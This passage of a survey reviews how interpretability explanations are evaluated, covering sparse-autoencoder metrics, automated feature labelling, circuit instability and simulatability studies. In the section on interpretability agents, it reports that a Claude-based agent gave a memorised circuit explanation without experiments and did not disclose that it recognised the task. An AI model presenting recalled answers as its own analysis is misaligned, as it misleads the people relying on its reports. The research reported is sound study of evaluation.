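where H_orig is the normal loss, H* the loss with rebuilt activations, and H₀ the loss with the activations set to zero. With invented losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the score is (3.2 − 11.0)/(3.0 − 11.0) = 0.975.

A score of 0.975 sounds nearly perfect, partly because zeroing the activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A rise of 0.2 in the loss means the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability than before. The score is also an average over ordinary text, so an SAE could lose the information behind a rare dangerous behaviour and still score 0.975.

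Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing each one as its own feature, with only one feature active at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

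### How automated scoring of descriptions works

SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers have language models write the labels and check them. Bills and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 for individual neurons. The version in SAEBench has four steps:

1. The researcher collects passages in which the feature is active. Some have the strongest activations, and the rest are a random sample that favours stronger ones.
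2. A language model reads these passages, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label.
3. A model acting as judge receives the label and 14 unmarked passages: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations, and two from a sample weighted by strength.
4. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is its accuracy.

If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 0.71. A score of 0.80 is only about 0.09 higher.

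Other versions ask the judge for different predictions. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four:

- *Simulation*. The judge predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- *Detection*. The judge says which passages activate the feature. The score, called AUC, is the chance that it ranks an activating passage above a non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.
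- *Fuzzing*. The experimenter marks certain tokens in a passage and the judge says whether they fit the label. The score is again an AUC.
- *Purity*. The judge rates how well passages match the label, and the score is high if the feature's strongest activations are all on matching passages.

### How a wrong label can score well

Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, of which 60 mention bleach and 40 mention drain cleaner. *Precision* is the share of the label's predictions that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the feature's active passages that the label predicts. Two candidate labels might do as follows (the figures are invented):

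| Label | Passages predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleach" | 62 | 60 | 97% | 60% |
| "Household products" | 500 | 100 | 20% | 100% |

The first label does not cover passages about drain cleaner. If bleach produces the strongest activations, a test that uses only the strongest examples will not reveal this gap, because all of those examples mention bleach. An auditor who searched the labels for "drain cleaner" would not find the feature.

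The second label is far too broad, yet it would do well in SAEBench. Of the 9,900 passages that don't activate the feature, 400 mention household products, so a random sample of ten would include 0.4 such passages on average. A judge that followed the label exactly would get about 13.6 of the 14 predictions right, or 97%. A better test would include near misses, such as passages about soap.

Sometimes the feature itself is irregular. In *feature absorption*, an SAE that has learned a feature for pigs can activate fewer features by leaving its "mammal" feature off whenever a pig appears. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that begin with S might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%. The label "begins with S" would still score well. If a safety team used a feature labelled "harmful request" as an alarm, and the SAE had a separate feature for one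 kind of harmful request, the alarm could miss requests of that kind.

Even a label with perfect precision and recall may be wrong about what the feature does. As Joshi and colleagues note, description scores show when a feature is active but don't confirm its causal role. Suppose a feature is active on all harmful requests and no others, but its only effect is to make "I" more likely as the first word of the reply. Amplifying it on a harmless request might produce "I'd be happy to help" instead of a refusal. The small model with the "refusal direction" had a similar feature.

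Van der Ben and colleagues see description scoring and interventions as complementary, since only scoring can currently cover millions of features.

### The same scores from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomisation check for heat maps to description scores, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

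- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose parameters were all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word looked different every time

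Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Detection scores were also similar for trained and random networks.

A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features for individual words. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure, which random networks preserve or even amplify. Their experiments with toy models give some support to both possibilities but don't settle which matters more.

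Critics replied that this is evidence about the scoring more than about SAEs. One commenter in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* argued that random networks still produce features for single tokens, which are the easiest to label. The commenter found three random-network features in the paper's appendix, all of this kind. The thread also quotes a similar experiment that Anthropic published in 2023, on a one-layer model with random weights. Its SAE found many features for single tokens such as "span" and "nature", plus others that responded to seemingly arbitrary bits of code or LaTeX. The Anthropic researchers concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

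Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

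The two sides therefore disagree less than the thread's title implies. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is evidence of learned computation only if the researcher also reports the score for a random network. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high detection scores on a random GPT-2, but those features did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different starting point.

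### How much the scoring procedure affects the score

Van der Ben and colleagues asked whether a feature would get the same score if someone repeated the evaluation with slightly different choices. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They changed the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the label, and the label's phrasing. Their measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation (ICC):

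ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its own score when the procedure changes. Near 0, the differences between features are mostly noise, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. The results were as follows, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
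|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Phrasing | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The random-draw row is the most worrying, because the draw should not affect the scores. Poor reliability across texts is less worrying, since a feature may really behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text. When features were scored by simulation, the top ten on the Pile and the top ten on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict.

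On all four measures and both models, the choices in the procedure together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the choice of texts accounted for 50%. The ranking of the designs also depended on the measure. The largest difference on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, between standard SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together. On fuzzing, the same two designs differed by only 0.01.

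Averages were much steadier than the scores of single features. Mean detection on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four collections of text. Noise from the random draw should largely cancel out over hundreds of features, so two SAEs tested with the same procedure can still be compared on their averages. The noise remains a problem for someone who picks the ten best-scoring features to study or steer. Averaging also does not correct for differences in the collection of texts or the labelling model, and published papers usually differ in one or the other.

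Van der Ben and colleagues kept the judge and the layer fixed, so their study may understate the instability. They describe their variance shares as approximate. They tested whether the scores are consistent, but consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. They want researchers to at least repeat the random draw and report the ICC or the overlap between the top features. Comparing the labels is not a substitute, because the labels stayed similar even when their scores changed.

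The finding also makes Heap and colleagues' result harder to interpret, because they relied mainly on fuzzing, the least reliable measure here. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the overlap between trained and random networks, because fuzzing clearly separated both from the control.

### SAEBench, RAVEL and AxBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most researchers judged new SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity alone. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Pythia-160M. The benchmark has eight tests:

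| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well? |
| Description scoring | Can a judge predict activations from a label? |
| Sparse probing | Can one feature, or a few, detect a known concept? |
| Absorption | Do a concept's main features miss some cases? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing features remove dangerous biology knowledge and leave other knowledge intact? |
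| Spurious correlation removal | Can ablating features remove an unwanted cue from a classifier? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does ablating one concept's features leave other concepts alone? |
| RAVEL | Can changing features alter one fact about a thing and leave other facts alone? |

In the test of spurious correlations, a classifier has learned to use gender as a cue for people's professions. The experimenter ablates a small number of gender-related features, typically 20, and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. If gender is spread over hundreds of other features, ablating 20 will not help much.

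Good reconstruction did not reliably predict good results on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight tests at typical levels of sparsity. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, loss recovered and description scores generally improved, but most designs did worse on the tests for absorption and spurious correlations.

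Huang and colleagues introduced RAVEL in 2024 as a separate benchmark for any method of finding concepts in activations. In the version that SAEBench uses, the experimenter copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The final score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. If the country changes in 80% of cases and the language stays the same in 90%, the score is 0.85. A version of DAS reached 0.87 and served as an approximate upper limit.

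RAVEL tests the effects of changing a feature, so it can expose one that is active on the right words but does not control the fact described in its label. But an intervention can score well by changing a few influential features, even if the rest of the concept is represented elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added the two ablation tests, in which removing a concept requires finding all the features that carry it.

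AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compares SAEs with simpler methods for detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. Prompting was best for steering, and simple methods such as subtracting average activations were best for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either. Simpler baselines also beat SAEs on several tasks in SAEBench. These results concern usefulness, and a feature that works poorly for steering can still have a true label.

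Newer work mainly adds controls rather than new tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applied SAEBench-style measures to SAEs with some of their parameters frozen at random values. These SAEs came within 3–8% of fully trained ones on probing with five features. When their random feature directions could move slightly during training, they reconstructed as well as fully trained SAEs of the basic design, and sometimes better. A good SAEBench result on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, unless the researcher shows how much better it does than a partly random one.

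### Agents that explain circuits

Language models can now also run experiments to find out what a component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains the parts of an already located circuit. The agent examines attention patterns, patches activations, writes new test sentences and revises its hypotheses. A second model, GPT-5, then compares the agent's explanations with those in published papers.

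On six circuit-analysis tasks, the agent's explanations were competitive with the experts', but agreement with experts was poor evidence that the agent had reached its explanations through analysis. When asked about the IOI circuit, Claude listed the heads by layer and number and described their functions, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. The agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, so readers of its reports could easily have missed the problem. On another task, Claude could guess an explanation close to the published one without doing the research.

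Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence at all by mixing the experimental results with shuffled versions. Accuracy on the IOI task barely changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. Below 70%, accuracy might have held steady because the agent was relying on memory or because it could still use the real results despite the noise.

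The experts can also be wrong. A published analysis called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against the published label would have lost marks for rejecting it.

Their alternative doesn't need expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so heads that an agent groups together should be interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping of the IOI heads in GPT-2 Small scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. This tests only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly.

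Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid published answers by using InterpBench's models, whose circuits are known. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 of these circuits with 163 components, and the program behind each circuit determines what its components do. They left out the IOI circuits because agents might remember them. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role, tests the proposal by intervening, and starts again if the test refutes it. With four different language models, it scored as follows:

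| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The first row overstates how well the agents did. There are only five role categories, and 72 of the 163 components belong to one of them, so giving that answer every time would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored only 0.59. Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. On a sample of 17 components, these grades agreed well with those of two human judges (0.76, where 0 is chance agreement).

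The stronger models usually began with hypotheses that fitted their observations. They more often failed later, when they designed incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed, or ended without settling on a hypothesis. Someone reading an agent's report can't easily tell from the plausibility of a hypothesis whether the agent managed to test it.

The benchmark's circuits are also small, averaging fewer than two components, so Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a published circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. But this circuit has no known underlying program, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that agents may remember published findings about naturally trained models.

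## Repeating the analysis under other reasonable choices

An explanation can pass the tests described so far and still depend on who produced it. Analysts choose a method, a set of prompts, a score and many smaller settings, and often have several reasonable options for each. If a second competent analyst would explain the same behaviour differently, the first explanation may reflect its analyst's choices as much as the model.

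### Attribution methods that disagree

XAI researchers ran into this problem with heat maps. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always applied several attribution methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in the scores themselves, since nearly all of them thought that scores from different methods were not comparable. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards denying a loan in one explanation and against denying it in another.

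Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures, four of which compare the top features of two explanations. Suppose two methods explain a loan decision as follows, where a plus sign means that the feature favoured approval (the example is invented):

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income + | Income + |
| 2 | Debt − | Debt + |
| 3 | Age + | Savings + |
| 4 | Savings + | Postcode − |

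The methods share three of their four top features, so *feature agreement* is 0.75. Income and debt have the same rank in both lists, so *rank agreement* is 0.50. Income and savings have the same sign, so *sign agreement* is also 0.50. Only income matches in both rank and sign, so *signed rank agreement* is 0.25. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user cares about.

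Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001 across pixels. Feature agreement was somewhat higher than rank agreement on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. But COMPAS has only seven features, so two random selections of five would share 3.6 on average, a feature agreement of 0.71.

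Some of the disagreement arises only because the methods measure different things. On the two tabular datasets, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, while the other two also take the size of the input values into account. A user who knows which measurement they need can rule out some methods before comparing heat maps.

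Few practitioners seem to choose this way. In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements, a figure based on the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no method, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

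*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. Users then see fewer conflicting explanations, but the training changes the model, and two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### Thousands of explanations of one small network

Mechanistic researchers can test rival explanations by intervening on the model, which might let them avoid the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether such tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

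The network was small enough to try every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to look for each one in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

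As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity may be part of the reason larger networks had more. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one interpretation.

XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so tests on it can rule out only a few hypotheses. A language task has far more inputs on which two explanations could make different predictions. But a language model also has vastly more candidate circuits, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

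### A circuit as an estimate from a sample

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that a circuit should come with a measure of uncertainty, like any other estimate from a sample. A researcher wants to know each connection's average effect over all prompts of a certain kind, but has only some of them. The search keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects, so a small change in the estimates can change which connections it keeps.

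They measured the overlap between circuits with the *Jaccard index*:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

Two circuits of 20 connections that share ten have 30 distinct connections between them, so their index is 10/30 = 0.33. The researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed (bootstrapping), and searched for a circuit in each. Across three tasks and three models of up to about a billion parameters, the average index was 0.56. It was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing figure is not strictly comparable with the others because it excludes one task that was too simple to paraphrase.

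Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 Small, the effect of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average. The faster gradient approximation that most circuit searches use was noisier, with a spread often larger than the average.

Changing the search settings could produce circuits with very little overlap. On the IOI task in a version of Llama 3.2, the circuit from one configuration had an overlap of only 0.07 with a typical circuit. But the IOI circuits had only three to 12 connections, so adding or removing a few changes the overlap a great deal. They also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so their disagreement is weak evidence that circuits that reproduce the model well would also disagree.

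Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which better methods or more data might reduce, from non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data. They suggest reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The field has no accepted standard to replace this rule of thumb. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

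Better estimation helps with some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) modified the form of edge attribution patching that did best on MIB. The modified version weights the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step, whereas the original weights all steps equally. With this change, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as before.

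Circuits still differed between prompt templates after the modification. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits for individual prompts overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits on two other tasks, including IOI, and concluded that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist.

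This doesn't necessarily conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because that figure compares circuits averaged over many prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average over the same mixture of templates can be stable even if it doesn't describe what the model does on any one of them. The difference matters for anyone who uses a circuit to change a model's behaviour. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit they had found on one prompt and patched it to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

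### Features that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Changing only the seed may produce different features from the same model and the same text, and Barez and colleagues list this among the known failure modes of SAEs. The unstable features from a GPT-2 with random weights don't show how common the problem is in trained models.

A researcher can check for this by training a second SAE with another seed and looking for the closest counterpart of each feature. If a "harmful request" feature has no close counterpart, the label may describe a quirk of one training run. But the second SAE may have split the same information into separate features for poisons and weapons, in which case both sets of labels could be accurate. The researcher would then need to compare the groups of features, for example by testing whether ablating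 each group has the same effect on refusals. Finding the same feature twice doesn't prove faithfulness either, because both SAEs could share a bias towards features that are easy to learn.

### A dispute about group-operation networks

Two accounts can also conflict because each research team noticed a different part of the same structure. This happened with small networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups. One such group is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must predict the result of doing one after the other.

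Lan and colleagues describe two conflicting studies of these networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the networks represent the rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same task and architecture and argued that the networks instead rely on *cosets*, sets of related rearrangements such as all those that move the first object to third place.

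In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both papers had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and each matrix in the first account only swaps them around. For rearrangements of five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This connects the two accounts, because all the rearrangements that send one vector to the same place form a coset.

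To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues asked how much each one helped to prove about the network's accuracy. Their procedure had three main steps:

1. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, the program calculates by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. The program calculates the largest possible difference between the outputs of the idealised and real networks. If the preference is large enough to survive that difference, the real network must also be right.

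If the explanation is wrong, any guarantee still holds, but the idealised network is a poor match for the real one, so the program can guarantee little. For rearrangements of five objects, the program used the new explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and it ran three times faster than trying every input. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

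That is good evidence that the new account is more complete. However, the team that proposed it also wrote the programs for the rival accounts, and someone else might have found a better proof. More than half of the networks also did not reach the 95% guarantee. The approach requires an exact mathematical description of the task, which is rarely available for the tasks language models perform. Lan and colleagues cite the dispute in arguing for a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, so that such conflicts become known sooner.

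### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured directly how often analysts with different settings would reach different conclusions. This August preprint uses a *multiverse analysis*, a technique from psychology in which researchers run every combination of defensible choices and report all the results. The model was GPT-2 Small and the task was IOI. The combinations covered seven choices, with every option taken from published software:

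- the objective that the search uses to score connections
- the kind of ablation
- how to alter the prompts used for patching
- the metric for evaluating the circuit
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the variant of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts

Mahale committed to the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but every run with one search objective crashed, leaving 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program converted into a short statement about where in the model the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The statements are modeled on what a company might file with a regulator.

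The main result is the *flip rate*, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses yield different statements. If N analyses produce a statement and n_c of them produce statement c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 between three statements. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 10×9 = 90. The flip rate is therefore 1 − 28/90 = 0.69, which means that 69% of pairs disagree. Mahale's results were as follows:

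| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The metric mattered more than any of the other six choices. Fixing any one of those six lowered the flip rate by at most about three percentage points. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections.

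The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers. These statements can be compatible, although Mahale calls them contradictory. A circuit of ten connections near the output could be part of a circuit of 10,000 connections that also includes most of the early layers. The flip rate drops sharply for circuits of equal size, which suggests that much of the headline figure comes from comparing small circuits with large ones.

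The 27% figure has the opposite problem, because it includes very large circuits that were almost certain to produce the same statement. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections did so, as did random circuits of those sizes. Among circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate ranged from 34% to 58%, depending on size. A person might hope to understand circuits of these sizes, so this range is probably the most informative result in the study.

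Circuit searches still do better than chance, with a flip rate of 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for random circuits of the same size. The advantage came from circuits of up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, random circuits had the lower flip rate, but only because a random selection that large touches nearly every component and so almost always produces the same statement.

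These percentages are not the probability that two real analysts would disagree, because analysts don't pick their settings at random and many would discard settings that Mahale counted. The threshold rule also rejected 78% of combinations that used one metric and under 1% of those that used another, so about half of the remaining analyses used the same metric. The study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the preprint appeared.

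### Whether different circuits can be the same explanation

Two circuits might share few connections and still carry out the same computation, in which case low overlap would exaggerate their disagreement. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this possibility in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and must copy the "D". They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

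Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuit search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but repeated searches with equally common tokens also returned different circuits. The difference therefore need not mean that the models had a separate mechanism for each kind of token. Connections found with one kind also helped with the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and swapping activations between rare and common tokens did no harm.

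They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, and the tests correctly distinguished the circuits. The main experiment could still have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, or differences between individual features within a component.

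Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse analysis were not interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits should answer the same prompts correctly, but agreement on individual prompts was only 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, about as often as guessing between two names, and circuits that answer at random would agree only by chance. Agreement was also low among larger, more accurate circuits, where guessing is a less plausible explanation.

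The two studies don't contradict each other, since Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but not the search method, while Mahale changed both. To decide between their interpretations, a researcher would first need to exclude circuits that do the task badly. The remaining circuits should give the same answers, including the same mistakes, when tested with the same ablation on prompts not used in the search. Their shared connections should be enough to do the task, and a model with two known mechanisms should fail these tests. If two circuits predict different behaviour on a new kind of prompt, running the full model on it would show that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

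Equivalence is enough to support a claim about what the model computes, such as that it copies an earlier token, but not a claim about where the computation happens. If one analysis locates a dangerous behaviour in early layers and an equally good one locates it in late layers, an engineer who disables only the early-layer circuit may leave the behaviour intact.

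## Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model

An explanation can hold up under every reanalysis without teaching the reader anything about the model. Simulatability tests measure how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. For example, someone who understands why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to advertise bleach with ammonia should predict that it will advertise bleach alone.

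### The protocol and its two variants

The basic procedure has two rounds. In the first, a participant studies some inputs with the model's outputs and predicts its outputs on new inputs. In the second, the participant also sees explanations and predicts again. The score is the difference:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Some tests of models' accounts of their own reasoning use a rescaled version, Normalized Simulatability Gain.

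Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished two kinds of prediction. In *forward simulation*, the participant predicts the output for a new input. After studying 16 requests with explanations, a participant might predict whether the model will advertise drain cleaner. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees one input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of that input. A participant might see the heat map for the bleach refusal and predict how the model would reply if "soap" replaced "ammonia".

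An explanation can easily spoil the forward test by giving away the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally suggested showing participants an explanation of the same input whose output they had to predict. But a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so participants could read off the answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) named three earlier studies that had tested participants on inputs whose explanations they had seen. Hase and Bansal avoided the problem by explaining one set of inputs and testing participants on another. In their counterfactual test, they explained the original input but not the edited one.

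Participants can also score well by ignoring the model and answering the question themselves. If a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly, a participant who judges the reviews correctly could predict its output about 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers this strategy's score to 50%. They also required a prediction for every input. Otherwise, an explanation method that covered only a few easy cases could have looked better than one that covered every case.

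### When six points are more than noise

Suppose participants predict the model correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them. If each figure comes from 100 independent answers, the standard error of the six-point gain is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.76 × 0.24/100) = 0.063

The 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either side of the gain, from −6 to +18, so the explanations may have done nothing or even harm. With about 420 answers per condition, the interval would just exclude zero. But a study of that size would miss a true six-point gain about half the time, because the measured gain would often come out a little lower. An 80% chance of detecting it requires

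n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.06² ≈ 855 answers per condition

Even this is too few if each person gives many answers, because some people are consistently better at the task than others. With 32 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55, to about 2,200 answers from 70 people per condition. Testing the same people on the same inputs in both rounds reduces this number, because many of the differences between people and between inputs cancel out.

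Hase and Bansal used the same people and inputs in both rounds, and one of their results is close to this example. LIME raised accuracy in the forward test by 5.7 ± 9.05 points, based on 190 responses. With the same gain, they would have needed about two and a half times as much data to rule out zero effect.

### Few explanations clearly helped

Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In 2,166 responses, the students predicted how one model classified film reviews and how another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation:

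- LIME
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the model's prediction
- a similar example that the model had learned to compare inputs with
- a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction
- a combination of these four

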